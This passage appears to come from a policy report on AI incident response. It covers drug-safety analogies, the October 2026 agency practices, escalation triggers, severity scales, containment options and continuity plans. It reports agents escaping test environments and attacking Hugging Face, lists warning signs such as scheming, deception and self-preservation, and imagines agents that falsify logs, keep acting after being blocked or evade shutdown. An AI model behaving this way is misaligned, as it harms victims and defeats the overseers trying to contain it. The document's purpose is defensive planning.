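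Models also have no dose. Graham and colleagues found a higher risk among people who took larger doses of Vioxx, which strengthened the case that the drug was the cause. The nearest equivalent for AI might be the number of questions a doctor asks or the share of drafts that staff accept without changes, but neither measures exposure as well as milligrams do. Models don't have a label listing every known side effect, either. A rule requiring developers to report "unexpected" harms would need a similar list, because without one companies could claim to have expected almost any harm.

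AI is easier to investigate in other ways. A drug company rarely knows how many people took each dose or what else they were taking, whereas a developer often has a log of every request and answer, subject to its privacy commitments. The developer can count how often the model recommended a particular dose, which gives the denominator that drug reports lack. It can also put the same question to the old and new versions a thousand times each. The equivalent test of a drug would mean giving a patient something that may already have hurt them. However, the logs don't record whether a nurse gave the dose or whether the patient bled.

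Finally, withdrawing an AI model can disrupt more than withdrawing a drug. When Merck withdrew Vioxx, patients lost one painkiller and could take another. A hospital that loses a model because of its dosing errors may also lose the tool it uses for discharge summaries and translations. A better first step would often be a restriction modelled on a REMS, such as blocking dose recommendations while leaving the rest of the service on. This works only if the developer can separate that use from the others and the fault is confined to it.

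### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Proposals to regulate AI like medicine predate today's chatbots. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed letting a federal agency keep certain algorithms off the market until tests showed they were safe and effective. In May 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a US Senate hearing that AI systems needed an FDA-like safety review before wide release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, developed the comparison in *Safe before sale* (2023), which called for developers to carry the burden of proof and for oversight to continue after release.

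Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell replied in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a simple approval system would fit frontier models poorly. Regulators would struggle to define the product, since one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third build it into a service. They would also face harms that nobody can yet describe well enough to test for. The risks may also spread to people who never used the product, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. Carpenter and Ezell did not reject approval outright, and thought better testing and experience with lighter rules might overcome some of these problems.

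Others object to licensing in general. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that it would concentrate the market in fewer companies. If so, it could also leave more hospitals dependent on the same few models.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider disagreement about borrowing from high-risk industries. Some writers think existing controls could move to frontier AI with minor changes. Others have tried hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices on machine learning, and found that the methods reveal real problems but need continuous monitoring after release. A third group would choose a different tool for each kind of harm, a view Kierans and colleagues lean towards.

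Most of these objections concern approval before release and are much weaker against monitoring afterward. Vioxx had passed the FDA's review, and only later trials revealed its danger. A government could require AI developers to collect and share reports of harm and investigate warning signs without first deciding whether each model was safe enough to sell. Enforcement would be difficult, though. A drug company that hides reports can lose its approval to sell the drug, but a regulator that had never approved an AI model would need another penalty that a large developer would take as seriously.

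## Setting severity levels, triggers, roles and drills

Merck kept selling Vioxx for years partly because nobody had agreed in advance how much evidence of harm would be enough to stop sales. AI developers have a similar gap. In October 2026, US agencies asked them to set criteria for recognising a control incident and to score its severity, but the agencies proposed no scores of their own.

### The ten practices of October 2026

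NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and install technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check that the monitors work, and secure them. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity. |
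| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that this applies especially to models awaiting release and models with reduced safeguards. The NSA's press release went further and strongly encouraged every organisation that uses such systems, which would include hospitals, to adopt the practices. A hospital could follow some of the advice, such as limiting what an agent can reach, but it could hardly check a developer's monitors.

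The first practice is to limit what agents can do. Developers should give each agent only the access its task needs, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway and, where possible, run it on machines they discard after one use. They should also block channels that agents could use to contact one another or copy a model's weights. Discarding the machines would destroy any message board left on them, though agents that reached an outside website could still keep notes there. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit weak points frequently. That seems right after a summer in which Google and Meta also reported escapes (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

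Two of the technical controls come close to being an emergency plan. One is a written policy that sets out the response to each listed scenario, with software to enforce it automatically. The other is a way to quickly block or end an agent's activity. According to Johnson, the agencies also want "shut down policies" on when to take a model or test offline, and want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart, after staff have explained the risks to them.

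Under the second practice, developers set the criteria and severity scores, run drills, bring in outside auditors and open a channel through which outsiders can report an incident. The channel helps only victims who know whom to call, and in July Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had broken in. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. That is a little harsh, since one of the ten practices is coordination with affected parties. But the guidance is for the company that runs the agent, and a victim may have to act before that company comes forward.

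The agencies warn against relying only on other AI systems to watch the agents. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies now rely almost entirely on such systems, because there is too much data for staff to read. That makes the fourth practice, checking the monitors, important. If staff plant ten runs in which an agent misbehaves and the monitor catches all ten, it could still be missing up to 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent, of such runs, at 95 per cent confidence. Catching a hundred out of a hundred would lower that limit to about 3 per cent, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour that staff had thought to plant.

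The agencies list severity scores as future work, along with ways to use AI systems to test the defences of critical systems. The lack of scores weakens the rest of the document, because the agencies say that some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. Until a common score exists, each company decides for itself how much of the guidance applies to its own incident. The plans NIST announced in November include updating its general incident response guidelines and possibly creating new resources for model developers.

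### Five ways to decide that an emergency has begun

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for an emergency response, no consistent approach to escalation in developers' safety frameworks, and no clear consensus on the best warning signs. Several kinds of trigger are available, but each can miss some emergencies.

| Trigger | Input | Rule | Output | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
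|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm already done | Deaths, injuries and losses | Harm passes a set amount | A report or an emergency response | Harm that the AI did not cause | Escapes, thefts and near misses; many small harms |
| Capability threshold | Test results for a model | The model reaches a set ability | More safeguards, or a pause in training or release | A model that could do harm but never does | Faults in ordinary use; abilities that tests fail to reveal |
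| Warning signs of lost control | Documented behaviour such as deception | Signs spread, or several appear together | A warning level from 0 to 5 | Laboratory findings; plain errors that look like deception | Wrong answers from a model that is under control |
| Weakened safety argument | New evidence about a released model | Any claim in the developer's argument becomes weaker | Notice to the government within 24 hours, and containment if needed | Small findings that barely affect a claim | Dangers that the argument never covered |
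| International escalation criteria | An incident and any related earlier ones | Eight criteria, applied in order | Escalate, alert or discard | Constant harms that always meet the criteria | Serious harm within one country |

Harm is the hardest trigger to dispute, but also the slowest. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that most triggers in the EU's AI Act and in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, require harm to have happened. A developer may see that someone has stolen a model's weights but never learn what the thief did with them. SB 53's thresholds are also high, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. An AI-assisted breach that affected 10,000 people could fall short of both. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's rules for banks, which use several smaller measures that staff can check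 during an incident, such as whether it affects over 10 per cent of users or lasts more than 24 hours.

Capability thresholds are better suited to deciding whether to release a model than to running an emergency. They rely on tests of what a model could do, and developers usually have time to consider the results. A result becomes urgent if the model is already in use when someone discovers the ability. The hypothetical tenfold dose would not cross a capability threshold, because the model is worse than its users believe. Somani and colleagues add that models may behave differently in tests and in real use, so thresholds can also be unreliable for release decisions.

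*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. All seven have already appeared somewhere, so an alarm triggered by any one of them would always be on. The warning level therefore depends on where the signs appear and how often. At Level 1 they appear only in research, at Level 2 in isolated cases in real use, and at Level 3 in a consistent pattern across deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control measures have failed and harm is occurring at scale.

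The July attack shows that these levels can be hard to apply. It began in a test, which suggests Level 1, but it measurably harmed a real company and the agents showed several of the signs, which suggests Level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues meant the levels for tracking risk and agreeing on responses before a crisis, so a duty engineer would need a more specific rule.

A fourth approach starts from the developer's own reasons for thinking a model is safe. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before they release a frontier system. The case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the system poses no unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model can't help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit software flaws.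 Evidence that it can would weaken the claim, and the developer would have to report this as an incident even if nobody had attacked anything. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest, so that the agency could coordinate containment.

I would expect this rule to catch more early trouble than the others, because

 it turns every broken assumption into a reason to call someone. But it also rewards developers for claiming little, since a shorter argument gives them fewer incidents to report. A regulator would have to judge the argument before relying on the alarm. Ortega also limits the scheme to national security and to publicly released systems, while noting that developers could write such cases for internal use too. As proposed, it would leave out the dosing error and most of the July attack, which ran mainly on an unreleased model.

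Gomez and colleagues propose criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. The first two are whether AI was a cause and whether the law excludes the field, as it may for military uses. The third requires immediate escalation, without waiting for harm, if an incident involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control. The fourth groups incidents that share a root cause. The rest cover severity, cross-border spread, irreversible damage and near misses.

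The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents, which led to five escalations, two alerts and three discards. The grouping rule raised the severity rating in one case, in which people used the chatbot Grok to make about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. One image might rate 2 or 3 on the five-point scale, but the whole series rated 4 or 5. The researchers were testing their own criteria on incidents they had chosen and that were already known to matter, so the test shows more about misses than about false alarms.

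Some harms are ongoing and have no clear start that could trigger a response. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A harm that is always present in many countries would meet the trigger criteria every day or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the normal rate of such a harm and escalating when that rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. The same method might suit a school district whose AI tutor slowly becomes less accurate.

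How sure staff need to be before they act depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that a real incident is under way, L the loss from letting it continue, and C the cost of stopping the system for nothing. Stopping is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as:

p > C / (C + L)

If a needless pause in a laboratory test does 1 unit of harm and a missed incident does 100, staff should pause the test once they think the chance of an incident is about 1 per cent. If needlessly stopping a clinical tool does 20 units of harm, because patients wait longer for treatment, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. These invented numbers show why a plan needs a lower threshold for pausing a test than for withdrawing a tool from hospitals. For the same reason, a small restriction needs a lower threshold than a full shutdown.

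### Turning evidence into a level

The US government already has a way of scoring cyber incidents. In US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, the user picks an answer in each of several categories, such as the effect on services, and the tool calculates a score. Each answer has a value s and each category a weight w. The tool adds up the products and places the total S on a scale from 0 to 100:

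Score = 100 × (S − lowest possible S) / (highest possible S − lowest possible S)

US-CERT recommends that organisations adapt the options and values to their own needs. An AI version would also need different categories, because one of the current ones describes the attacker and a control incident has no attacker.

Averaging can also hide severe harm in a single category. With eight equally weighted categories, an incident that is as bad as possible in one and harmless in the other seven scores only 12.5 out of 100. Using only the worst category's score can understate an incident that does moderate harm in several. When Gomez and colleagues used numerical definitions of severity, the deepfake case and a case of psychological harm each reached Level 3 in several categories but Level 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine them. A sensible scale would raise the level for either one severe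 finding or several moderate ones together.

The four-level scale below is a made-up example and does not describe any company's or government's practice. China's emergency system also has four grades but defines them differently. The example scale applies to an imaginary agent that 400 clinics use to draft appointment letters. The agent is allowed to read medical records but not change them.

| Level | Evidence (any one item is enough) | Whom to call | Who may act without further approval |
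|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An unexplained change or complaint at one clinic | The developer's on-call engineer and the clinic's contact | The engineer may suspend the agent at that clinic |
| 2 | Proof that the agent changed a record in a way that could affect treatment | The incident commander, technical lead and liaison | The commander may suspend the agent for that customer and its supplier |
| 3 | The same change at an unrelated clinic; serious harm to one patient; or several Level 2 problems at once | All customers, the software suppliers, the health regulator and the developer's executives | The commander may cut the agent off from records everywhere |
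| 4 | Changes at ten or more clinics; several patients seriously harmed; or an agent that keeps acting after staff block it | Government emergency contacts and the cloud provider | The commander may shut the agent down everywhere |

At 9.10 one morning, a nurse finds that a patient's penicillin allergy has disappeared from the record. A colleague may have deleted it by mistake, so the case starts at Level 1. The engineer suspends the agent at that clinic, saves its logs and asks for the clinic's audit trail, since an agent's account of its actions may be wrong. At 9.35 the audit trail shows that the agent deleted the entry. A patient could die if an allergy is missing from the record, so the case moves to Level 2, and the liaison asks the clinic to check that day's prescriptions by hand.

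The technical lead then picks one clinic at random from another supplier's customers and finds the same kind of deletion there, which raises the case to Level 3. By 10.05 the commander has cut the agent off from records everywhere, and the liaison has sent a warning to all 400 clinics. A full search finishes at 11.20 and finds altered records at 40 of them. The case moves to Level 4, and the commander shuts the agent down. The commander also calls the government contacts, mainly because some clinics haven't answered and a regulator may be able to reach them.

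A match at a second clinic raises the probability of a shared fault far more than matches at the next 38. Suppose that after the first report the staff see a 10 per cent chance that the agent is at fault everywhere and a 90 per cent chance that the problem is local. The chance of finding the same deletion at a random unrelated clinic is one in 1,000 if the problem is local and one in ten if the agent is at fault everywhere. A match therefore multiplies the odds of a shared fault by 100, from 1:9 to about 11:1, which is a probability of 92 per cent. The second clinic has to be chosen at random, because a search of all 400 clinics would turn up at least one coincidental match about a third of the time even if the problem were local.

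Few of the five triggers would have helped by 10.05. No patient had come to harm and no model had crossed a capability threshold. A national security case would probably not cover allergy lists, and the international criteria would barely apply to clinics in one country. The agent's unauthorised editing might count as a warning sign, but the developer had not detected it and learned of it from a nurse.

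### Who is in command

Fire services in California developed the modern incident command system after the wildfires of 1970, when crews from different agencies struggled to work together. Its central rule is that one person is in charge and everyone else knows who that is. An AI developer can use the same structure with three main roles.

The **incident commander** sets the severity level, chooses the action and records why. The commander need not be the most senior person or the best engineer, and should not debug the model, because someone absorbed in a fault is likely to lose track of time. The **technical lead** looks for the cause, carries out containment and tells the commander how certain the findings are. The **liaison** speaks to the affected services and reports back what only they know, such as how many patients are at risk and how long a ward can manage without the tool.

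A single liaison who spent five minutes on the phone with each of 100 hospitals would need more than eight hours. The developer therefore needs a way to message them all at once and see who has replied, and several people to call those who haven't. In September 2026, CISA, the FBI and foreign cyber agencies published advice for service providers on communicating during outages (Edwards, 2026, *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance on Outage Communications*). An AI developer could use this advice to draft its messages in advance.

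The hospital needs a commander too, since the developer can't tell nurses what to do. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, separates the responsibilities of providers and consumers in its AI incident response framework. The two commanders should have each other's direct numbers, because a software supplier's help desk may not understand why a call is urgent.

Security staff are the obvious choice for these roles, but they may begin by looking for an intruder. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, which found that 95 per cent were unintentional. Most of those systems were much simpler than today's agents, so the share may have changed. Brennen, of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, lists nine topics that a response policy should cover. They include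 who decides, who is accountable, and when to keep watching a system instead of stopping it. Watching can reveal what an agent is trying to do, but it would be hard to justify while the agent was deleting allergy records.

It can take weeks to find out why an AI system failed. Brennen therefore wants every system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment, so that the commander has a tested option ready while investigators look for the cause.

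### Keeping commercial pressure out of the decision

The commander in the clinic example can shut down a product without asking anyone, which many companies would hesitate to allow. In ordinary cybersecurity, senior leaders may keep the authority over drastic steps such as shutting down a critical service, according to Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. The October guidance also gives executives a part in decisions to pause. Executives can weigh the wider consequences, but they may be asleep when a decision is needed, and they are the most exposed to pressure from customers and investors.

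One way to reconcile the two is to make stopping easier than restarting. The person on duty can stop the system when a trigger agreed in advance occurs, and must then tell the executives. Only a named executive can approve a restart, after hearing from the technical lead and signing a statement of the remaining risks. The company's leaders still have a say in how much disruption is acceptable, but only when they approve the triggers, before any sales are at stake.

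Commercial staff have information that the commander needs to protect patients, such as how many hospitals rely on a tool and what they would do without it. A plan can let the sales team supply these facts through the liaison but otherwise keep the team out of the discussion, because the revenue from those hospitals doesn't bear directly on patients' safety. It also helps if nobody's bonus depends on uptime during an emergency, and if the commander reports to someone outside the product team.

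Staff will still hesitate if a false alarm could hurt their careers. Aviation investigators examine near misses without assigning blame, and an AI company could likewise promise not to blame anyone who stops a system in good faith. Somani and colleagues recommend disclosure channels and protection for whistleblowers, which would let employees report a manager who overruled a trigger. Outside auditors could compare the alert log with the actions that followed, but their independence is disputed. Johnson reports that critics say OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research groups and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms.

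### What exercises have tested

Most public exercises have been tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a scenario without touching a live system. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute version with assigned roles. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes while officials are relying on it to judge a video that could have grave geopolitical consequences. The players have to decide what to do with the tool. The scenario is a good test of judgement and involves no attacker. Brennen concludes that few organisations are prepared for AI failures, but the slides include no figures on how the players did.

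CISA has run two larger exercises. The first, in June 2024, brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft site in Virginia, according to SecurityWeek. Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises* lists OpenAI, Amazon, Nvidia, the FBI and the NSA among the participants. The scenario concerned threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of systems connected to it. A control incident without a computer breach might not have fit that description.

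For the second exercise, CISA invited critical infrastructure companies that were adding AI to their operations, and used it to test a draft playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. The goals listed in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* included examining how companies respond and finding opportunities to share information. In statements that CISA published after the first exercise, partners say that practising together was valuable, but they don't describe what went wrong, which is what another company would most want to know.

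The Institute for Security and Technology held two exercises on loss of control to test its working group's suspicion that policymakers knew little about it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the exercises revealed a real gap in knowledge about the consequences. The organisers had expected to find this gap, and they give no scores or comparison group, so their finding is closer to useful testimony than to a measurement. If the finding is right, a developer that calls a government contact at Level 4 may first have to explain what an agent is.

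These accounts contain almost nothing about speed. An exercise based on the forty clinics could record how long staff took to declare each level, how many clinics confirmed the warning within 30 minutes, and whether the commander stopped the agent or waited for permission. Holding it unannounced on a Sunday would also test the telephone list. Some drills should be false alarms, because staff who have only practised for real emergencies may learn to shut everything down. In their October guidance, the agencies ask developers to hold drills, and publishing those few results after each one would take little effort.

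## Stopping a model while keeping essential services running

In the forty-clinics example, the commander first cut the agent off from patients' records and shut it down only when the damage turned out to be wider. Most emergencies allow a similar choice between mild and harsh measures. A mild measure may not stop the harm, but a harsh one can also cause harm, and how much depends largely on what hospitals, schools and utilities have prepared.

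### Containment measures, from mildest to harshest

O'Brien and colleagues list 20 ways to restrict a model, from blocking one user to destroying the model and its data. The table below covers the main ones for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The times are rough estimates for a company that has already built and tested the controls.

| Measure | Likely speed | What it stops | Whom it harms |
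|---|---|---|---|
| Block a user | Seconds to minutes | Misuse from a known account | That user, and anyone who reaches the model through the same account |
| Limit a function | Minutes for a filter or switch; weeks for retraining | One kind of output or action | Everyone who relies on that function |
| Restrict a sector | Minutes to hours | Use where a fault would be most dangerous | Organisations in that sector, including those with no problem |
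| Return to an earlier version | Minutes to hours | Faults that arrived with an update | Customers whose software needs the newer version |
| Withdraw the model | Minutes to hours | All use by customers | Every customer without a fallback |
| Shut it down | Minutes for known copies; days if some are missing | All activity, including inside the company | The same customers, and staff whose own tools run on the model |

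Blocking works when one customer is causing the trouble and the developer can tell which one. Paying customers are fairly easy to identify, but the developer may not be able to identify a nurse who uses the model through a supplier's software. If someone steals that nurse's password, the developer may be able to block only the supplier's account, which would cut off every hospital the supplier serves. A developer can also admit only a list of trusted customers. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the company rejects that option because attackers could break into the trusted accounts and continue the attack.

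Developers can also slow a model down by capping the number of requests it handles. Tech Policy Press (2024) recommended this to gain time to respond to large-scale misuse such as phishing. It would do little if the model were drafting wrong doses, since halving the number of drafts would still leave half the overdoses.

The developer might limit a function by filtering out dose recommendations or removing an agent's permission to change records. O'Brien and colleagues suggest reducing the amount of text a model can consider at once, which makes it less capable and so less useful to an attacker. But the same limit might cause a clinical tool to miss an allergy on the first page of a long record. Retraining is slower and less certain than these limits. Training on human feedback can steer a model away from dangerous answers, but the model may still be able to produce them.

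To restrict a model's use in one sector, a developer has to know what its customers do with the model. It could quickly switch off a product made for hospitals, but a doctor who asks a general chatbot about a dose looks much like any other user. Some staff who lost the hospital product might turn to the chatbot, which may have fewer safeguards.

Rolling back to an earlier version undoes a bad update while keeping the service available. *AI Security Priorities* calls for tools that can do this automatically, using saved versions that the developer knows to be safe. Establishing that a version is safe takes work, because the old model may contain the same fault, which nobody had noticed, or a weakness that the update repaired. When it is unclear whether a rollback would help, O'Brien and colleagues would allow the developer to withdraw earlier versions too. The developer also needs enough computing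 power to run the old version for everyone at once.

If a developer withdraws a model, customers lose access, but the developer's own staff and agents may keep using it. A shutdown ends every running copy. In July 2026, only a shutdown could have stopped OpenAI's research model, which had no customers to cut off. The most drastic forms of shutdown cut power to the machines or delete the model. Deleting it early is rarely sensible, because investigators would lose evidence and engineers could no longer test a repair. Keeping a copy on a disconnected machine would preserve the evidence and let engineers test repairs.

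*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) recommends choosing among these measures by working out where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. Whoever controls it may work for a cloud provider or a network company, so the developer needs that person's phone number too.

Some decisions to stop a model can't wait for a phone call. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers where a failure would happen too fast for people to respond and the company has defined the danger clearly, with manual controls for anything it failed to foresee. They also describe the cord on Toyota's production line that any worker could pull to stop work. A hospital could have a similar control that lets the pharmacist on duty turn off dose recommendations there without asking the developer.

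### Copies outside the developer's control, and models inside the company

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't block their access, return their copies to an earlier version or shut them down. It can publish a warning and a repaired version, and ask websites and cloud providers to stop offering the faulty one, but each user decides whether to comply. Tech Policy Press judged the usual containment tools minimal or non-existent for such models. Only the hospital or supplier running a copy can shut it down, so it needs its own plan for doing so.

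Nobody can recall a downloaded model, which is also an advantage in an emergency because its users keep access to it. Hugging Face used a downloadable model to finish its July investigation after commercial models refused to help. A hospital might keep one on its own machines as a fallback, if someone there watches for warnings about it.

A developer may be unable to stop a licensed copy of its model. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) imagine a mid-sized company that licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and gives the company false logs. The developer has no operational control over the adapted agent or its hardware, so shutting down its own copies of the model would not stop the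 agent.

Colgan and colleagues describe six escalating responses to such an agent. Staff monitor it, disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials, shut down the model, close the data centre, compel network companies to cut the connection, and finally cut the electricity. Each step can fail. For example, the agent may hold credentials that nobody knows about, or one network path may stay open. Even cutting the power may not work. In two recent events, backup supplies kept data centres running after the centres lost their grid connection. Whether a government could order the later steps is a legal question. A developer can reduce the need for them by writing a right to stop the model into its licences and keeping a list of who runs it.

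Models used inside the company need another set of controls, because there are no customers to block and the danger comes from what an agent can reach. Staff have to be able to end the agent's processes, revoke its credentials, isolate its machines and find every other copy, which took OpenAI ten days in July. NIST, NSA and CISA want such controls ready for near misses as well as incidents. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer.

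Developers rely on AI monitors to watch their agents. If staff want to stop the model that the monitoring system runs on, they will need another way to watch the agents that are still running.

### When control is costly or impossible to recover

All these measures assume that someone can still reach a working switch. Gruetzemacher considers far worse cases, in which AI systems already operate outside anyone's control, and separates those where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. The first kind needs a response plan. No response would help with the second, so the useful work has to come earlier and aim to keep control possible to regain. One example is building autonomous machines that cannot run without a person's cryptographic approval.

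Gruetzemacher then divides the costly cases by cause. In an accidental loss of control, many AI systems might interact faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a stock market crash. The remedy is a circuit breaker, which automatically disconnects the systems and allows a quick reset. In an adversarial case, an AI system is working against the people trying to contain it. Those people would take progressively stronger steps and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. A quick reset would be a serious mistake here, yet staff may not know at first which kind of case they face. The framework offers little help with that problem because it doesn't cover detection or verification.

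It also sorts responses into three classes by how much they disrupt society. Class 0 responses disrupt at most one data centre. Class 1 responses restrict networks, computing or robots more widely. Class 2 responses shut down critical infrastructure such as power, which would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher reserves them for when humans are about to lose control over the future.

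Two of Gruetzemacher's recommendations also matter in ordinary emergencies. The first is that a damaged circuit breaker should default to disconnection. This is sensible for the developer, but a hospital could then lose a sound model without warning because the breaker had failed. The second is to make society better able to withstand containment, partly because officials will authorise drastic action more readily if they expect the damage to be manageable. The same reasoning applies to shutting down a single model.

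### When stopping is worth the cost

Suppose that stopping a model would fully avert a harm H if the danger is real, and would cost S whether it is real or not. If p is the probability that the danger is real, stopping averts an expected loss of p × H. It is therefore worthwhile when p × H is greater than S, or:

p > S / H

If the harm would cost $2 billion and stopping the model would cost $40 million, staff should stop it once they think the probability of harm is above 2 per cent. If hospitals have backups that cut the cost of stopping to $4 million, the threshold falls to 0.2 per cent. Good backups therefore justify stopping the model on much weaker evidence, which usually means stopping it sooner.

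The earlier formula for false alarms, C / (C + L), included the harm from stopping only when the alarm was false. Here patients lose the tool even if the alarm is genuine. The two formulas give nearly the same answer when stopping does much less harm than it would prevent. In this case the earlier formula gives 1.96 per cent and this one gives 2 per cent.

However, few measures prevent all of the harm, and shutdown is rarely the only option. If a measure prevents a share e of the harm, the threshold becomes S / (e × H). Staff should also compare the measures, as in this invented example, where H is still $2 billion.

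| Measure | Cost | Share of harm averted | Net benefit if p = 0.5% | Net benefit if p = 2% | Net benefit if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block dose recommendations | $2 million | 60% | $4 million | $22 million | $238 million |
| Return to the earlier version | $8 million | 90% | $1 million | $28 million | $352 million |
| Shut the model down | $40 million | 100% | −$30 million | $0 | $360 million |

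At 2 per cent, a shutdown only breaks even compared with doing nothing, while a rollback gains $28 million. A shutdown becomes the best of the three options only above 16 per cent, so the 2 per cent threshold is right only when the alternative is to do nothing.

Money is also a poor measure when people may die whether or not the model is stopped. Suppose a suspected fault would kill 100 people if it is real, and a sudden shutdown would cause one death by delaying treatment. If only the number of deaths matters, staff should stop the model when the chance that the fault is real exceeds 1 per cent. But the patient who dies because of the shutdown might have been in no danger from the fault, and some doctors would not accept that death when the fault is so unlikely to be real. Backups ease the dilemma by reducing the deaths from stopping. A developer that counts its own lost sales in S but leaves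 patients' deaths out of H will stop too late.

The estimates may be badly wrong. Suppose staff think there is a 90 per cent chance that a real fault would do $200 million of damage and a 10 per cent chance that it would do $20 billion. The average is $2.18 billion, so they should stop the model once the probability of a real fault reaches about 1.8 per cent. If they used only the most likely figure, $200 million, they would wait until the probability reached 20 per cent. The unlikely worst case accounts for most of the expected harm, and a tired engineer working from the reports so far could easily leave it out.

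Both figures also change with time. A ward can often do without a drafting tool for an hour with little harm, but after a week patients are waiting longer and staff are exhausted. A short pause may therefore be justified even when a long one is not, and investigators can use that time to find out whether the danger is real.

### What a hospital, a school system and a utility need

A hospital's continuity plan starts with a list of what each AI tool does and how long each ward can manage without it. Discharge summaries can wait until the afternoon, but urgent tasks such as medication checks require paper forms and a named person to do the work by hand. Staff also need a recent copy of every patient's medication and allergy records that they can read without the network, the AI tool or the main records system.

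Manual work takes longer, so the hospital has to plan for fewer patients. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients in 400 minutes with AI-drafted notes, and writing the notes by hand adds four minutes to each visit. The doctor can then see only 16 patients in the same time, so the hospital's plan should list in advance which four appointments can move to another day.

A few minutes' notice would let wards print current medication lists before a model is switched off. But hospitals can't rely on notice, because the developer may have to switch the model off without warning if its output is dangerous. Hospitals also need enough forms and staff for a long interruption. Restrictions last several months in one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, and cyberattacks already keep hospitals on downtime procedures for more than 24 days on average.

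Practice working without AI matters because some younger doctors may never have written notes without it. One ward could work a shift without the tool every three months, with the first exercise on a quiet day with extra staff. The hospital should record how much slower the work was and which information nobody could find, then repeat the exercise at night.

Schools can usually tolerate an interruption better than hospitals or infrastructure operators can, and for many lessons a textbook is an adequate substitute for an AI tutor. But some pupils depend on AI to read text aloud, caption lessons or translate them, and may be unable to take part without it. School plans should give these pupils priority for any backup. Schools also need paper versions of each test for exam weeks, a rule for extending deadlines, and offline copies of class lists, coursework and marks for teachers.

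When an AI tutor is faulty, rather than just unavailable, the school has to decide what to do about marks the tutor has already given and which lessons to repeat. It can do this only if it has kept the pupils' original work and recorded which version of the tool marked it. A district could practise by teaching one unit a term without AI and ending it with a closed-book test, which might also show that pupils had been learning less than their homework suggested.

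Many pupils use general chatbots through their own accounts, and the developer may not know which school they attend. The district therefore needs its own way to warn parents and pupils.

If an electricity company loses its forecasting model on a hot afternoon, staff still have to decide how much power to buy. The company can run an older statistical model alongside the new one every day, so that staff don't have to start it during a crisis and already know how accurate it is. Suppose demand is 10,000 megawatts, and the usual forecast can be wrong by 2 per cent and the older model's by 4 per cent. The company would then need 400 megawatts in reserve instead of 200. It should arrange to buy the extra 200 in advance, because neighbouring companies that used the same model will be looking for power too.

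Agents that control equipment are harder to stop safely, because stopping one halfway through a task may be dangerous. An agent at a water company might have opened one valve and not yet closed another. Each pump and valve therefore needs a safe setting that it returns to when the agent disconnects, and operators need local controls that work without the network. Operators should also keep printed diagrams and lists of normal settings on site, and practise taking over partway through a task as well as when no task is under way.

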